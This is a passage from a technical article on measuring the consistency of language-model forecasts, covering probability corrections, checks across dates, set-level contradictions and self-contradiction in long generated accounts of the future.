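Moving a model's forecasts to the nearest consistent probabilities requires no new information. Because real outcomes obey the rules of probability, this correction can never increase the total squared error over a group of related questions, but it can make an individual forecast worse. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second probability can't exceed the first, so the nearest consistent answer is 45% for both. If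 the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction improves the second forecast but moves the first away from its true value.

Averaging ten forecasts also helps separate random errors from systematic ones. If the inconsistency were independent noise, averaging would remove 90% of the squared error. It removed 76% for events and their opposites but only 21% for full sets of alternatives, so GPT-5.1's errors on full sets seem to be systematic.

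### Several dates at once

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), an early test of consistency over time, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast 50 quantities in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The forecasts for each quantity had to move in one direction over time. Yuan and colleagues cite the paper as finding that early models broke this rule for sports records.

Andrews and Sarkar tested links between days by asking about combined events, such as a stock rising on both of the next two days. For the same number of questions, guaranteed profits were 0.0021 higher per unit staked when the answers had to be consistent across days. That increase is about the same as GPT-OSS-120B's total inconsistency on the 14 questions about the next day.

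They also asked about a single day's return 2, 5 or 10 years ahead. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, so inconsistency was no worse at 10 years than at 2. But a stock's return on one day in 2035 probably has much the same distribution as its return tomorrow, so the model hardly needs to account for what could change by then. The test also does not compare the answers for different years.

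A stricter requirement is that a model's current forecast equal the average of the forecasts it would make after learning more. Otherwise, the model's own predictions imply that its forecast will shift in a particular direction. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study in which models violated this rule when they generated the further observations themselves, and fine-tuning reduced the violations. That setup is similar to future-conditioning, where a model writes the news for 2030 and then continues from it to 2035.

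None of these experiments applied the rule about dates to generated documents. Researchers could have a model write many encyclopedia entries on Mars exploration, dated 2030, 2035 and 2040, and count how many for each date describe a crewed landing. Apart from sampling noise, the share should not fall at later dates.

### From a few questions to a whole world

Forecasts can be consistent in pairs but inconsistent as a set. Suppose a model gives each of three teams a 50% chance of winning the same trophy, and gives any two of them no chance of both winning. Each pair is consistent because its chances add up to 100%, but all three add up to 150%. Andrews and Sarkar's method would detect this because it searches for bets against all the answers at once, though it only tests events that someone chose to ask about.

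A consistent forecaster can also be completely wrong. Answering 50% to everything satisfies the rules for opposites, rewordings and averages over a condition. A forecaster who is certain that nothing will change after the training cutoff passes every logical check, so these tests can't distinguish a good extrapolation from a description of the present with a later date. They also don't detect claims that are logically compatible but implausible together. A page from 2040 could report that all cars are electric and that drivers are buying twice as much petrol as in 2025 without breaking any of the rules above. Yuan and colleagues mention such "soft" relationships as a subject for future work.

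Their corrections also do not change the original forecaster, so GPT-5.1 would still give the inconsistent answers if someone asked it again after the Qwen model had reconciled them. The combined system is more consistent, but this does not show that either model has a coherent view of the future. The system also needs another model to supply the related questions, and a long description of 2040 would contain far more relationships than anyone could list.

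Documents that a model generates separately don't have to agree with one another, but each one has to be consistent with itself. For example, two articles dated 2035 can name different presidents, because each may describe a different possible future. A single article contradicts itself if it has both people holding the office on the same day.

Research on fiction suggests that such contradictions often take time to appear. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) had models continue simulated worlds for 20 steps and recorded the first contradiction in each. Of these, 37% for a group of Qwen models and 56% for a group of frontier models appeared after step 10. *Lost in Stories* (2026) provides 2,000 prompts for studying the same problem in long stories and sorts the errors into 19 types. Neither benchmark tests forecasts, but a model that contradicts itself in long fiction will probably also do so in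 a long account of 2040, and a test that stops after the first page could miss it.
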